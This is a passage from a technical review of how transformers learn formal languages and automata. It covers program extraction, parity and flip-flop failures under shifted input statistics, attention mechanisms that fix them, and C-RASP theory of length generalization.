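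A clear attention pattern can also be irrelevant to how a network does its task. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer network to copy its input, which requires no information from other positions because the residual connections can carry each symbol straight to the output. Some heads still attended only to closing brackets, a pattern that looked meaningful but could not explain the copying.

This is a serious problem for conclusions based on attention maps alone, including those about the bounded line. Attention isn't always arbitrary, though. When Wen and colleagues fixed the output of the first layer so that it contained only each bracket's type and depth, the average variation fell to 0.24. They also accept that researchers can still work out a particular network's circuit by studying its parts together. The evidence for the scan in Li and colleagues' networks is stronger because it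 comes mainly from patching, with attention maps as additional support.

### Extracting a whole program

A more ambitious response is to turn the entire network into a readable program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) does this for small transformers. RASP is a family of programming languages, including C-RASP, with operations that correspond to those of a transformer. The method first rewrites the network as an equivalent but huge program. It then removes parts that have little effect on the output and replaces learned operations with simple ones, such as "attend to the previous position". For a network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

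One of the extracted programs handles a single type of bracket nested up to four levels deep. It uses uniform attention to find the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker among the symbols so far. If A and B are the numbers of opening and closing brackets, the program applies three rules:

- Another opening bracket may follow if A − B < 4.
- A closing bracket may follow if A > B.
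- The string may end if A = B.

After three opening and two closing brackets, the shares are 3/6 for opening brackets, 2/6 for closing brackets and 1/6 for the start marker. The difference between the first two is 1/6, which is less than four times the start marker's share, so another opening bracket is allowed. All the shares have the same denominator, so the program doesn't need the length of the string. On valid strings, A − B is also the state of the automaton, so this is a constant-depth shortcut. The network uses uniform attention to count, which is clear from the whole program, although an attention map would look uninformative.

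Other networks used variations of this algorithm. For depths 2 and 12, the networks gave different weights to opening and closing brackets, which made the programs more complicated. For depth 3, the method failed because it couldn't replace the network's normalisation steps with simpler linear ones.

Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols, tested whether they still worked at lengths of 51 to 150, and tried to extract a simple program from them. They counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the network at every position on at least 90 per cent of strings. Extraction succeeded for 9 of the 14 formal languages on which networks generalized to longer strings, and for none of the three on which they didn't. The researchers take this as evidence that networks that generalize tend to contain simple programs. But extraction failed for the other five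 languages on which networks generalized, so a failed extraction doesn't prove that a network has no simple algorithm. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) looks for automata in a different setting, inside models that write out their intermediate states.

### Attention maps as a source of ideas

Attention maps can still suggest hypotheses that researchers then test by other means. In *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with four heads on the symmetries of a plane tiled with equilateral triangles. There are infinitely many of these symmetries, but a finite automaton can process the strings that describe them. The symbols in each string, 1, 2 and 3, stand for reflections in the three sides of a triangle. Different strings, such as 121 and 212, can describe the same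 symmetry.

In one version of the task, the network had to predict which symbols can come last in a shortest string for a given symmetry. The final position attended more to every second symbol, which led Grigsby and colleagues to a rule that they then proved. Only the last two symbols of a shortest string can qualify. The last always does, and the second-to-last does if, taking every second symbol back from the last, two in a row are the same. In 121, the first and third symbols match, so a shortest string for the same symmetry can also end in 2.

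In the other version, the network predicted which symbols can come first, and its attention concentrated on the beginning of the string. Grigsby and colleagues proved that the first six symbols are always enough if the string is the alphabetically first of the shortest ones. When they hid all but the first five symbols from the network, its accuracy remained high. This is better evidence than the attention map alone that the network relies on the beginning of the string, but it doesn't show what the network does with those symbols.

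Even detailed studies of a network's internals can reach different conclusions. Grigsby and colleagues cite studies of networks that combine two elements of a finite group. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) proposed that such networks represent the elements as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues (2024) re-examined this interpretation and proposed one based on quotient groups, which group the elements into classes.

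## Why do learned shortcuts fail when input statistics change, and can training prevent it?

A learned shortcut can fail when some symbols become more or less common, even if the inputs are no longer than those in training. Transformers that have learned parity make mistakes when most of the bits are 1s, and those that have learned to store a single bit make mistakes when writes become unusually rare or frequent. Adding such inputs to the training data helps more than any other change to training. Since 2025, new attention mechanisms have solved or nearly solved the single-bit memory task without this added data.

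### Parity with too many or too few 1s

Liu and colleagues trained transformers and an LSTM to output the parity at every position of 40-bit strings in which each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. They then tested the networks on 40-bit strings in which the share of 1s ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The LSTM kept perfect accuracy, but the transformers' accuracy, averaged over 25 training runs, fell sharply as the share moved away from 50 per cent.

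The transition rule and string length were the same as in training, but the number of 1s differed. If 90 per cent of the bits are 1s, a 40-bit string contains 36 of them on average. When each bit is independently equally likely to be 0 or 1, only about one string in 11 million has 36 or more 1s, because only 102,091 of the 2⁴⁰ possible strings have that many.

| Share of 1s in the test | Expected number of 1s in 40 bits | Training strings with at least that many |
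|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | More than half |
| 60% | 24 | 1 in 7 |
| 75% | 30 | 1 in 900 |
| 90% | 36 | 1 in 11 million |
| 95% | 38 | 1 in 1.3 billion |

In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues used at most 5 million sequences per run. Even that many would probably include none with 36 or more 1s.

This is a problem for a network that works like the one-layer counter, whose table needs a separate entry for every count. The entries for 34, 35 and 36 don't help with 37, so a network that never learned the entry for 37 may give the wrong output at that count.

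However, the transformers did worse on low counts of 1s than on high ones, which suggests that they don't look up only the count. Low counts occur near the beginning of every training string, so a network that used only the count would have been trained on them millions of times and should find strings with few 1s easy.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned a link between the count of 1s and the position. In training, 27 per cent of strings have a count of four at position 8, but only one in 12 million has that count at position 40. In test strings with 10 per cent 1s, a count of four at position 40 is typical. As further evidence, accuracy on low counts improved considerably when they trained networks with randomly shifted position numbers, which weakens the link.

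A network can easily acquire such a link, because if it averages over all earlier symbols, it needs the position to recover the count. This explains why low counts can cause errors, but not why they cause more errors than high counts, since at position 40, exactly four 1s are as rare in training as exactly 36.

### Relying on the count instead of the state

Liu and colleagues conclude more generally from the parity experiment that a network that doesn't update the state step by step has to compute an intermediate variable, such as a count, instead, and that its training data then have to cover the values of that variable as well as those of the state.

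Parity has two states and two symbols, so the transition rule has only four cases, and each occurs about ten times in a 40-bit training string. Changing the share of 1s makes some cases more common but doesn't create new ones, so a recurrent network that has learned all four can handle any mixture. A network that counts 1s has to handle 41 possible counts at position 40, and counts that almost never occurred in training can become common when the share of 1s changes.

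Some shortcuts don't have this weakness in theory. When the associative scan computes parity, it composes only identities and swaps, so each composition is again one of just four cases, whatever the share of 1s. Liu and colleagues suggest that their logarithmic-depth construction may help researchers find shortcuts that withstand changes in input statistics.

The transformers' failure is therefore evidence that they were counting rather than running a scan. The evidence is indirect because the experiment measured only the networks' outputs. A network that ran a scan could also fail if its attention worked only on typical strings.

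### Testing one bit of memory

The same five researchers studied memory, the other component of constant-depth shortcuts, in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023). They trained networks on strings that alternate between instructions and bits. The instruction w writes the next bit to memory, i marks the next bit as irrelevant, and r requires the network to output the stored bit. After "w 1 i 0 w 0 i 1 r", for example, the correct answer is 0.

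Every string has 512 symbols, which form 256 instructions. The first instruction is a write and the last is a read. In the training strings, each instruction in between has an 80 per cent chance of being "ignore", a 10 per cent chance of "write" and a 10 per cent chance of "read". The researchers scored only the answers to reads. They counted any accuracy below 100 per cent as a failure, because larger automata combine many flip-flops and a single error can spread.

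Two of the three test sets changed the mix of instructions.

| Test set | Share of "ignore" | Average writes per string | Reads tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 80% | 26 | 26,508 |
| Sparse | 98% | 3.5 | 353,875 |
| Dense | 10% | 115 | 345,781 |

Sparse strings test memory over long distances. In training, the chance that 100 instructions in a row contain no write is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. In the sparse set it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. About 6 per cent of the reads in the sparse set come more than 200 instructions after the last write, which practically never happens in training. In dense strings, the last write is usually close, but the model has to pick it out from many older writes.

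Liu and colleagues trained 500 copies of their main transformer, which had six layers and 19 million parameters, on 160,000 strings. They report that the networks that converged made no errors on the first test set but often made errors on the sparse and dense sets. They call these errors attention glitches.

Error rates differed greatly between runs with identical settings and between points in the same run, even after performance on ordinary strings had levelled off. Changing only the order of the training data or only the starting weights changed the error rate. The errors occurred at many different distances from the last write.

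The LSTM had one layer and 133,000 parameters, and it trained on a twentieth as many strings. It made no errors on the sparse or dense sets in any of 100 runs.

The transformers do not seem to have looked only at the last few symbols. If they had, they would have had to guess on most sparse strings, but they were mostly right on those. They also would have done well on dense strings, and they did not.

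### Attention spread over too many positions

Liu and colleagues propose two explanations for the glitches. One is dilution, the spreading of softmax attention over many competing positions. Suppose the last write scores 5 points higher than each of the n ignored instructions after it. Its share of the attention is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n),

which is 94 per cent for n = 10 but only 37 per cent for n = 250.

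A network can tolerate dilution by learning to give ignored symbols a value of zero. These symbols then weaken the signal from the write without changing its content, and the normalisation step can restore the signal's strength. Older writes are harder to neutralise because they look just like the newest one and, on average, half of them contain the wrong bit.

This can cause sporadic errors. Suppose the newest write scores 3 points higher than every older write, which gives it as much weight as about 20 older writes (e³ ≈ 20). The answer is the bit with more total weight. At the end of a typical training string, there are 25 older writes, so the answer is wrong only if at least 23 of them contain the opposite bit. This happens in about one in 100,000 strings. At the end of a typical dense string, there are 114 older writes, and the answer is wrong if at least 68 of them contain the opposite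 bit, which happens in about 2.5 per cent of strings.

With the same weights, this network would probably make no errors on a thousand ordinary strings but about 25 on a thousand dense strings, counting only the final read.

### Confident attention to the wrong symbol

Attention that always copied from the single highest-scoring position would avoid dilution, but the highest score can be at the wrong position, which is the other explanation Liu and colleagues give.

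They analyse a one-layer network in which the encoding of a position is proportional to its number. When position t looks back at position j, the score contains a term proportional to j and another proportional to t × j. Suppose these terms are 0.03j and −0.0001tj, and everything else about two writes is equal. Each step towards the present then changes the score by

0.03 − 0.0001t.

At t = 100, this is +0.02, so newer writes score higher, as they should. At t = 300 it is zero, and at t = 500 it is −0.02. A write 400 positions older than the newest one then scores 8 points higher, and it gets 99.97 per cent of the attention split between the two.

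A positive coefficient in the second term causes the opposite problem. The bonus for recent positions grows with t², so an ignored symbol eventually scores higher than a single write near the beginning. Liu and colleagues prove that such a network can work at every length only if this coefficient is exactly zero.

Attention drift also occurred in practice. A one-layer network trained on 500-symbol sequences was tested on an 834-symbol sequence with only two writes. It attended to the correct write early in the sequence, but towards the end it attended only to recent symbols that contained no information about the stored bit.

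A similar conflict can arise without a change in length. *TRA* (Opper, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard attention treats a symbol's content and its distance as separate contributions to the score, so favouring one weakens the influence of the other. Suppose the score falls by 1.5 points per symbol of distance. A write then scores 3 points higher than a write one instruction earlier, because an instruction and its bit take up two symbols. But a write 100 instructions back loses 300 points to distance, so it can outscore the ignored symbols after it only if being a write adds more than 300 points.

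A bonus of that size would be enough for nearly all reads in training, but too small for many reads in the sparse set. A smaller penalty for distance would help with sparse strings, but it would make neighbouring writes in dense strings harder to tell apart. The theoretical construction for the flip-flop avoids this conflict by using very large scores. For 512 symbols, it gives each write a bonus of about 5,000 points, enough to outweigh any difference in position.

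*Unique Hard Attention* (2025) connects the glitches to the limits of softmax transformers with fixed precision, which can't reliably find the newest of many writes. The paper suggests encodings that favour recent positions work well in practice partly because they make the newest write easier to find. But those limits apply to inputs of unlimited length, so they can't by themselves explain why networks fail at 512 symbols, a length for which a solution exists.

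### Which changes to training helped?

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to compare possible remedies, with at least 25 runs for each main setting.

| Change | Main benefit | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse and dense strings added to training | By far the fewest errors on both sets | Errors in 19 of 25 runs |
| 3 or 10 times as much ordinary training | Fewer errors on sparse strings | More errors on dense strings |
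| Different network size | No consistent benefit | Errors on both sets |
| Strong dropout on the input vectors | About 100 times fewer errors on sparse strings | Some errors |
| Loss that rewards sharp attention | Large reduction on sparse strings | Some errors, including confident ones |
| Fixed instead of learned position encodings | Largest reduction on dense strings | No clear benefit on sparse strings |

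Adding rare strings to the training data was the most effective remedy. Networks trained on an equal mixture of ordinary, sparse and dense strings made far fewer errors on all three, and 6 of the 25 runs made no detectable errors. A perfect score doesn't prove that a network simulates the flip-flop exactly. The sparse and dense test sets together contain about 700,000 reads, so a network that fails once in a million reads would have about a 50 per cent chance of passing.

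This remedy removes the change in statistics and doesn't make the network less sensitive to such changes. The researchers knew which kinds of strings the tests would contain and added those kinds to the training data. We can't tell from this result how these networks would handle a third kind of unusual string, such as one with a long quiet stretch between two dense ones.

More training on ordinary strings produced much smaller gains. By the probabilities above, the main transformer's training set contained about 4 million reads, and only around 70 of them came more than 100 instructions after the last write. Ten times as much data would include about 700 such reads, still a tiny share of the total.

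The dropout that worked best randomly set half of the numbers in the input vectors to zero during training. Liu and colleagues don't explain why it helped so much with sparse strings. Weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and dropout in other parts of the network also reduced errors in some settings, but none of these methods eliminated the errors.

The attention-sharpening loss directly targets dilution. One version adds a penalty proportional to the entropy of the attention weights,

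H = −(α₁ log α₁ + … + αₜ log αₜ).

The entropy is 0 if one position gets all the weight and 4.6 if 100 positions share it equally. Networks trained with this penalty had much cleaner attention patterns. In one six-layer network, a head attended only to the latest write, as in the theoretical solution.

But sharp attention can also focus on the wrong write. Some small networks learned to attend to a write near the beginning of the string. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because early positions are visible to all later ones, so a network gets more training in attending to them. This error was more common when half of the training symbols were writes than when a tenth were. That fits their proposed distinction between the two kinds of failure, since sharpening reduces dilution but doesn't determine which position gets the most attention.

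The best networks trained without rare strings used dropout, a suitable position encoding and a sharpening penalty whose strength changed during training, but they still made some errors. Changing the softmax temperature, which makes all attention sharper or softer by the same factor, didn't eliminate errors either and mostly made them worse.

### Language models and the light switch

Liu and colleagues also tested language models that had never been trained on the flip-flop task. They translated the task into stories in which Alice turns a light on or off and Bob eats a banana or an apple. The model had to complete the sentence "The light is turned". Each prompt began with a short example to show the model the pattern.

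Three sizes of GPT-2, a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX were each tested on 500 stories of each length. The larger models did best, but all of them became less accurate as the stories got longer. In an informal test in May 2023, ChatGPT with GPT-4 followed the rules of the original task and answered correctly on strings of up to 400 symbols, but made errors on longer ones.

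The researchers suggest that attention glitches cause some of the errors language models make about information in their own prompts. The light-switch test is weak evidence for this. A model can fail because it misunderstood the task from the example, and the researchers couldn't check how similar the stories were to its training data. They leave the idea as a hypothesis. (Newer language models come up in a later section.)

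### Attention mechanisms that solve the flip-flop

The 2023 study left open whether any transformer could master the sparse and dense sets without training on such strings. Opper and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with eight existing methods of handling attention or position and a new one of their own. The networks had four layers and represented each position with 256 numbers. All nine variants were perfect on ordinary strings.

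| Method | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| No position encoding | 0.15 | 99.97 |
| Learned vector for each position | 27.4 | 90.6 |
| Learned bias for each distance | 41.2 | 70.5 |
| Rotary encoding (RoPE) | 100 | 72.8 |
| Random increasing position labels | 12.6 | 86.9 |
| Forgetting Transformer | 100 | 93.4 |
| Differential Transformer | 100 | 77.8 |
| Contextual position encoding (CoPE) | 100 | 95.1 |
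| Threshold Relative Attention (TRA) | 100 | 100 |

*Percentage of strings answered correctly, average of four runs.*

The first and fourth rows clearly show the conflict between content and distance. Without a position encoding, a network can easily find a lone write far away, but it has no good way to choose the newest of many. Networks with rotary encoding, the standard in many large language models, could choose the newest of many writes but had trouble finding a lone write far away.

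The new method, TRA, resolves the conflict by applying the two criteria in sequence. It first removes every position whose content score is zero or less, then measures distance by counting only the positions that remain. In "w 1 i 0 i 1 w 0 i 1 r", a head that keeps only the writes puts the newest write at distance 1 and the older one at distance 2, however many ignored instructions lie between them.

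A position at distance k has its weight multiplied by δᵏ, where the network sets δ between 0 and 1. If all writes have the same content score, the newest one receives a share of at least

δ / (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.01, that is at least 99 per cent, whether there are two older writes or two hundred. Ignored symbols receive no weight, so long gaps don't matter either.

Opper and colleagues say TRA is the first transformer they know of to solve the benchmark completely. This is a clear advance on the 2023 results, although it is based on four runs, far fewer than the LSTM's 100. A harder test used longer inputs and required the network to find the symbol before or after the first or last occurrence of a trigger. TRA's accuracy on this test ranged from 95.6 to 100 per cent, depending on the instruction.

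A different solution comes from *PaTH Attention* (2025), which lets the symbols between two positions change how those positions compare. Standard attention computes a score from a query vector q at the current position and a key vector k at the earlier one. PaTH multiplies in a matrix for every symbol in between,

H = I − βwwᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and β and the vector w depend on the symbol. If β = 1 and w has length 1, the matrix removes everything that points in the direction of w. A write could therefore erase the feature by which a read would recognise older writes. With β close to 0, the matrix changes almost nothing, which is suitable for ignored symbols.

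A one-layer network with this mechanism made no errors on ordinary or dense strings and had an error rate of 0.0001 per cent on sparse ones. A network of the same size with rotary encoding had error rates of 6.9 per cent on ordinary strings and 40.3 per cent on sparse ones. The Forgetting Transformer, which can give less weight to older positions, did only slightly better on sparse strings, with an error rate of 36.3 per cent.

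The comparison exaggerates the weakness of ordinary transformers. With one layer, they hadn't fully learned even the training task, while Opper and colleagues' four-layer networks had. The standard solution uses two layers, one to connect each bit with its instruction and one to find the latest write. Still, PaTH's near-perfect score with one layer is strong evidence that its mechanism suits the task. PaTH also makes attention more like recurrence, since its product of matrices has the same form as the updates in some linear recurrent networks.

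### Sharper alternatives to softmax

Other researchers replace softmax itself. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, use a family of functions called α-entmax, which can give irrelevant positions a weight of exactly zero. For α = 2, the weight of position j is

max(0, sⱼ − τ),

where sⱼ is its score and the threshold τ makes all the weights add up to 1. A position that leads all others by at least 1 point gets the entire weight, whether it has ten competitors or ten thousand. With softmax, the same lead would give it 21 per cent of the weight against ten competitors and 0.03 per cent against ten thousand.

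This eliminates dilution whenever the lead is large enough, but an ignored symbol with the highest score would also get all the weight. A fixed α can also exclude too many positions, because the gaps between scores tend to grow with input length. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore let each head learn how to rescale its scores as inputs get longer.

Veličković and colleagues keep softmax but adjust its temperature based on the entropy of the attention weights. They don't use fully hard attention because large transformers tend not to train well with it.

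An experiment in *Attention at Absolute Zero* separates the effect of soft attention from the effect of wrong scores. Networks learned to pick the highest-priority item from sets of at most 16. One network compared the priorities directly but combined the results with soft attention weights, and its accuracy fell to 42 per cent on sets of 4,096. With the same learned parameters but hard selection, it was right on at least 99.96 per cent of sets, so it had learned the right comparisons and failed only because of the soft attention weights.

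In other networks, the scores themselves were off by a few thousandths of the range of priorities, which made no difference among 16 items but decided the outcome among thousands. Hard selection can't correct such errors. Making the same swap from soft to hard attention in a trained flip-flop network could help determine how many of its glitches come from dilution.

### Why counters need a different remedy

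Most of these methods make it easier to find one position among many. Counting requires even attention to all positions, and its errors arise later, when the feedforward block receives a count that was rare in training. Sharper attention doesn't supply the outputs the block hasn't learned for such counts. A penalty on spread-out attention could even make counting harder to learn.

Broader training data should help counters more directly. Suppose each 40-bit training string had its own share of 1s, with every share from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. All 41 possible counts would then be equally common at position 40, so about 12 per cent of strings (5 in 41) would contain at least 36 1s, instead of one in 11 million. The possible counts at each earlier position would also be equally common, so low counts would no longer occur mainly near the beginning.

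This works for parity because the count is an obvious candidate for the intermediate variable. A network simulating an automaton with many components may rely on quantities that nobody has identified, and then it isn't clear which rare inputs the training data should include. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem for parity by making the transformer write out every state and favour recent positions. This gave perfect accuracy at every share of 1s but lost the speed of the shortcut.

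## On which automata do transformers generalize to longer inputs?

Ordinary transformers can generalize to much longer inputs on automata that they can simulate by counting symbols and comparing the counts. On other automata, including parity and the flip-flop, accuracy usually collapses once inputs are slightly longer than those in training. A theorem explains the successes under idealized assumptions about training, and an algorithm from August 2026 can decide whether transformers can simulate a given automaton by counting and comparing. The evidence for the failures comes mainly from experiments.

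### Training at length 40, testing up to 128

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 8 to 128 in steps of 8. One task was to compute parity, and the other was to track two kinds of brackets nested up to four levels deep. The transformers' accuracy, averaged over about 25 runs, fell sharply on inputs longer than 40 symbols. An LSTM was perfectly accurate at every length on both tasks.

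The positional encoding is a likely cause, because the encodings of positions 41 to 128 never occurred in training. Liu and colleagues therefore added a random whole number between 0 and 400 to all the position numbers in each training batch, so that training covered every position in the test. Accuracy on longer inputs rose considerably on both tasks but was still not perfect. Removing the positional encodings had a similar effect. This makes sense for parity, where the order of the symbols doesn't matter, but Liu and colleagues found the improvement on brackets harder to explain. A network without encodings still has some information about position, since position t can attend only to positions 1 to t.

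They also compared their usual encoding, which describes a position by waves of different frequencies, with a linear one that grows in proportion to the position number. On the nine-position line, both worked about equally well at length 40, but the wave encoding was much worse at length 80. In another task, the network had to report each time the string so far consisted of complete copies of "abab". The wave encoding had a clear advantage at length 40, probably because waves suit a repeating pattern, but it lost much of that advantage at length 80.

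Unseen positions therefore explain only part of the failure. If a network computes parity by counting ones, unseen counts are another likely cause. A 40-bit string has at most 40 ones, but a random 128-bit string has 64 on average, and only about one in 75,000 has 40 or fewer. Shifting the position numbers doesn't train the network on these larger counts.

Randomized positional encodings go further than shifting by drawing increasing position numbers at random from a large range during training. Five symbols might get the numbers 3, 17, 42, 90 and 121, so the network trains on high position numbers and wide gaps even when the strings are short. But like shifting, this doesn't supply the counts missing from short strings. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) cites the 2023 study of randomized encodings by Ruoss and colleagues among those in which parity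 solutions for short inputs failed on longer ones. In Opper and colleagues' flip-flop test, random increasing labels did badly on dense strings even when the length didn't change.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an open question how much length generalization could improve with better positional encodings. It adds that general-purpose alternatives may not easily outperform ordinary learned encodings or no encodings at all.

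### A programming language for counting

Whether a transformer generalizes to longer inputs depends on the task as well as the encoding. Researchers use the programming language C-RASP to predict on which tasks transformers will generalize. A C-RASP program runs at every position of a string. It can check the symbol at the current position and count the positions so far that meet a condition. It can also add, subtract and compare counts, and combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not".

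The following program, adapted from one by Yang and colleagues, recognises correctly nested brackets of one kind that are at most two levels deep:

1. A = the number of opening brackets so far
2. B = the number of closing brackets so far
3. There is an error at this position if A − B is below 0 or above 2
4. E = the number of positions so far with an error
5. Accept if E = 0 and A = B

The table shows how it runs on the invalid string "())(".

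| Symbol | A | B | A − B | Error here? | E | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | 0 | 1 | No | 0 | No |
| ) | 1 | 1 | 0 | No | 0 | Yes |
| ) | 1 | 2 | −1 | Yes | 1 | No |
| ( | 2 | 2 | 0 | No | 1 | No |

At the end, A equals B, but the program still rejects the string because E never goes back down.

To handle two kinds of brackets, a program only needs more counts. For each level of nesting, it can count the round brackets that opened at that level and subtract those that closed there. The difference is 1 if a round bracket is currently open at that level and 0 if not. Liu and colleagues' bracket task therefore has a C-RASP program too.

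A transformer can compute these counts with uniform attention. The comparison "A is greater than B" works the same way for 50 symbols as for 5,000, so the network doesn't need a separate table entry for each count.

Parity is different because its answer keeps alternating as the count rises. A program contains a fixed number of comparisons, so it can divide the possible counts into only a fixed number of ranges, and the last range contains infinitely many odd and even numbers. For the flip-flop, a program can count how many times each value was written, but it has no operation for finding the latest write. These are only intuitions, but Huang and colleagues prove that neither task has a C-RASP program.

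An extended version of C-RASP adds two kinds of positional test. Periodic tests can check, for example, whether a position number is even. Local tests can look at nearby symbols, such as the one just before. The extended language can recognise even-length strings of a's, which ordinary C-RASP can't, but it still can't express parity or the flip-flop.

### A guarantee under idealised training

Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised learner generalizes to longer inputs on every task with a program in the extended language. For each n, the learner considers transformers that can process up to n symbols. It keeps those that give the right output on every input of length up to n/2 and picks one with nearly the lowest complexity. Complexity is the sum of the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and a penalty on attention that depends on position. If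 the task has a program, then once n is large enough, every network chosen this way is correct on all inputs of length up to n.

The proof relies on a single program describing the solution at every length, which means the lowest possible complexity stays bounded as n grows. Only finitely many algorithms fall below any fixed complexity. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, and the learner discards it once n/2 reaches that length. Once all the wrong ones are discarded, the learner can only choose a correct algorithm.

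Some pairs of positions are too far apart to occur together in training, so without the positional penalty, a network could handle them arbitrarily and still fit the training data perfectly. Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary training has a similar effect to the penalty, because the random starting weights of a wide network tend to keep position-based attention small. They also assume that the network's internal computation doesn't change when the whole input moves to a different place in the context. Random position shifts encourage this but don't enforce it.

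Real training differs from this learner in more basic ways, because gradient descent uses a sample of strings rather than every string up to some length, and it may not find the simplest network that fits them. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls C-RASP the standard formalism for studying what such transformers can do, but its guarantees still depend on an idealised learner.

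The theorem also gives no value for N₀. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) finds limits on the necessary training length for simple cases. For a one-layer C-RASP function whose numbers have precision p, a training length of order p² is enough in an idealised setting. But *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that for C-RASP as a whole, even with only two layers, no algorithm can calculate a training length that is always sufficient from the size of a program. It does give a formula for a restricted part of C-RASP that is equivalent to fixed-precision transformers, but there the training length may have to grow exponentially. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (October 2026) gives further bounds for fixed-precision networks with several layers, but leaves gradient-based training to future work.

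So no one can tell from the theory whether training on inputs of up to 50 symbols is enough for a particular task. Huang and colleagues checked this by training transformers at those lengths and testing them on inputs of 51 to 100 and 101 to 150 symbols. The tasks included 17 regular languages from Bhattamishra and colleagues' benchmark. Huang and colleagues found programs in the extended language for 13 of them and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalized on those 13 but not on the other four. A string counted as correct only if the network was right at every step. The researchers chose the network settings partly by performance at lengths up to 100, so the results at 101 to 150 are the better test.

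The same pattern held for tasks beyond finite automata. Transformers learned to copy longer strings if no symbol was repeated, but they failed when symbols could repeat. Huang and colleagues can explain this failure by how much information must pass from the first half of the input to the second. Any task that the transformers in their theorem can perform needs an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and copying an arbitrary string needs far more. This argument can't rule out any finite automaton, because a few bits are always enough to describe its state. They therefore had to use results from mathematical logic for parity and the flip-flop.

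### Deciding which automata have a program

Until 2026, researchers had to find a C-RASP program for each regular language or prove that none existed. Yang and colleagues replaced this with a general test. Their theory works like the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition, but its building block is a counter that can hold any integer. The first counter adds a fixed amount for each symbol. The amount each later counter adds can depend on both the symbol and the earlier counters. A language has an ordinary C-RASP program exactly when a finite series of such counters can recognise it.

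A counter may only compare the earlier counters with fixed thresholds. Without this restriction, two counters could recognise any language. The first would track the position t, and the second would add 2ᵗ whenever the symbol is a 1, so its final total would encode the entire string.

For a regular language, the test searches for useful counters in rounds. Yang and colleagues run it on the transition maps, but the idea is easier to see on the automaton itself:

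1. Give each symbol a weight so that the weights add up to zero on every loop, meaning every input that takes the automaton from some state back to the same state.
2. The running total then depends only on the current state. If two states have different totals, the counter can tell them apart.
3. In the next round, let the weight of a symbol also depend on the totals from earlier rounds.
4. Stop with success when the counters can tell all the states apart, or with failure when a round separates no further states.

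An error that later input cannot fix, such as an unmatched closing bracket, puts the automaton in a permanent error state. The test treats this state separately because a program can detect it by counting errors.

Two languages with similar descriptions illustrate this. Strings in (ab+bbaa)\* consist of any number of blocks "ab" and "bbaa" in any order, and strings in (ab+aabb)\* are built the same way from "ab" and "aabb". In both languages, the block "ab" forces the weights of a and b to cancel, so a can count as +1 and b as −1.

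| Progress within the current block | Total for (ab+bbaa)\* | Total for (ab+aabb)\* |
|---|---|---|
| Between blocks | 0 | 0 |
| After a | 1 | 1 |
| After b | −1 | Not allowed |
| After bb | −2 | Not allowed |
| After bba | −1 | Not allowed |
| After aa | Not allowed | 2 |
| After aab | Not allowed | 1 |

Each language has one pair of states with the same total. For (ab+bbaa)\*, these are the states after "b" and "bba". A second counter distinguishes them by adding 1 for a b read when the total is 0 and subtracting 1 for a b read when the total is −1. It is 1 after "b" and 0 after "bba", and it is back at 0 at the end of both kinds of block, so this language has a program.

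A program for (ab+aabb)\* must distinguish "a" from "aab". Because "ab" is a block, the weight of an a read at total 0 must cancel the weight of a b read at total 1. These are also the first and last steps of "aabb", so its two middle steps must cancel each other. The second counter therefore has the same value after "aab" as after "a". This round separates nothing new, so further rounds can't help, and the language has no program.

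Yang and colleagues trained transformers on both languages with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. The transformers generalized to the longer strings for (ab+bbaa)\* but not for (ab+aabb)\*. Earlier classifications, based on circuits or on the standard decomposition of automata, can't explain this difference.

The test takes time polynomial in the number of transition maps. This is efficient for small automata, but an automaton with n states can have up to nⁿ maps, or 10 billion for ten states.

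A quicker check can rule out many automata without a search. A map is idempotent if applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. If further symbols can turn one idempotent map into a different one and then back again, the automaton has no C-RASP program. The flip-flop fails this check because "write 1" and "write 2" are both idempotent, and further symbols can turn either one into the other. Automata that count modulo a number also have no program, because every automaton with a C-RASP program is aperiodic. But an aperiodic automaton that passes the first check isn't guaranteed to have a program.

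### Results on 175 languages

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 125 regular languages, most of them generated automatically. For each language, they trained transformers on 8,000 strings of up to 50 symbols to output the automaton's state after every symbol, and held back another 2,000 strings for testing. They then tested the transformers on strings of up to 500 symbols.

The networks had no positional encodings, to match the theory. Yang and colleagues also put a separator after each symbol and had the network predict the state at the separator. Otherwise, a network could solve a task such as "is the latest symbol a b?" without attention, because the vector at the current position already contains the symbol. This doesn't work if irrelevant symbols can follow the b, which makes the task a flip-flop.

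On languages with a program, accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training length. On languages without one, it dropped rapidly, usually soon after length 50. Training with ten times as many strings on 100 of the languages didn't change this. The pattern also held for another 50 languages with more complicated descriptions, when transformers trained on lengths up to 200 were tested on lengths up to 500.

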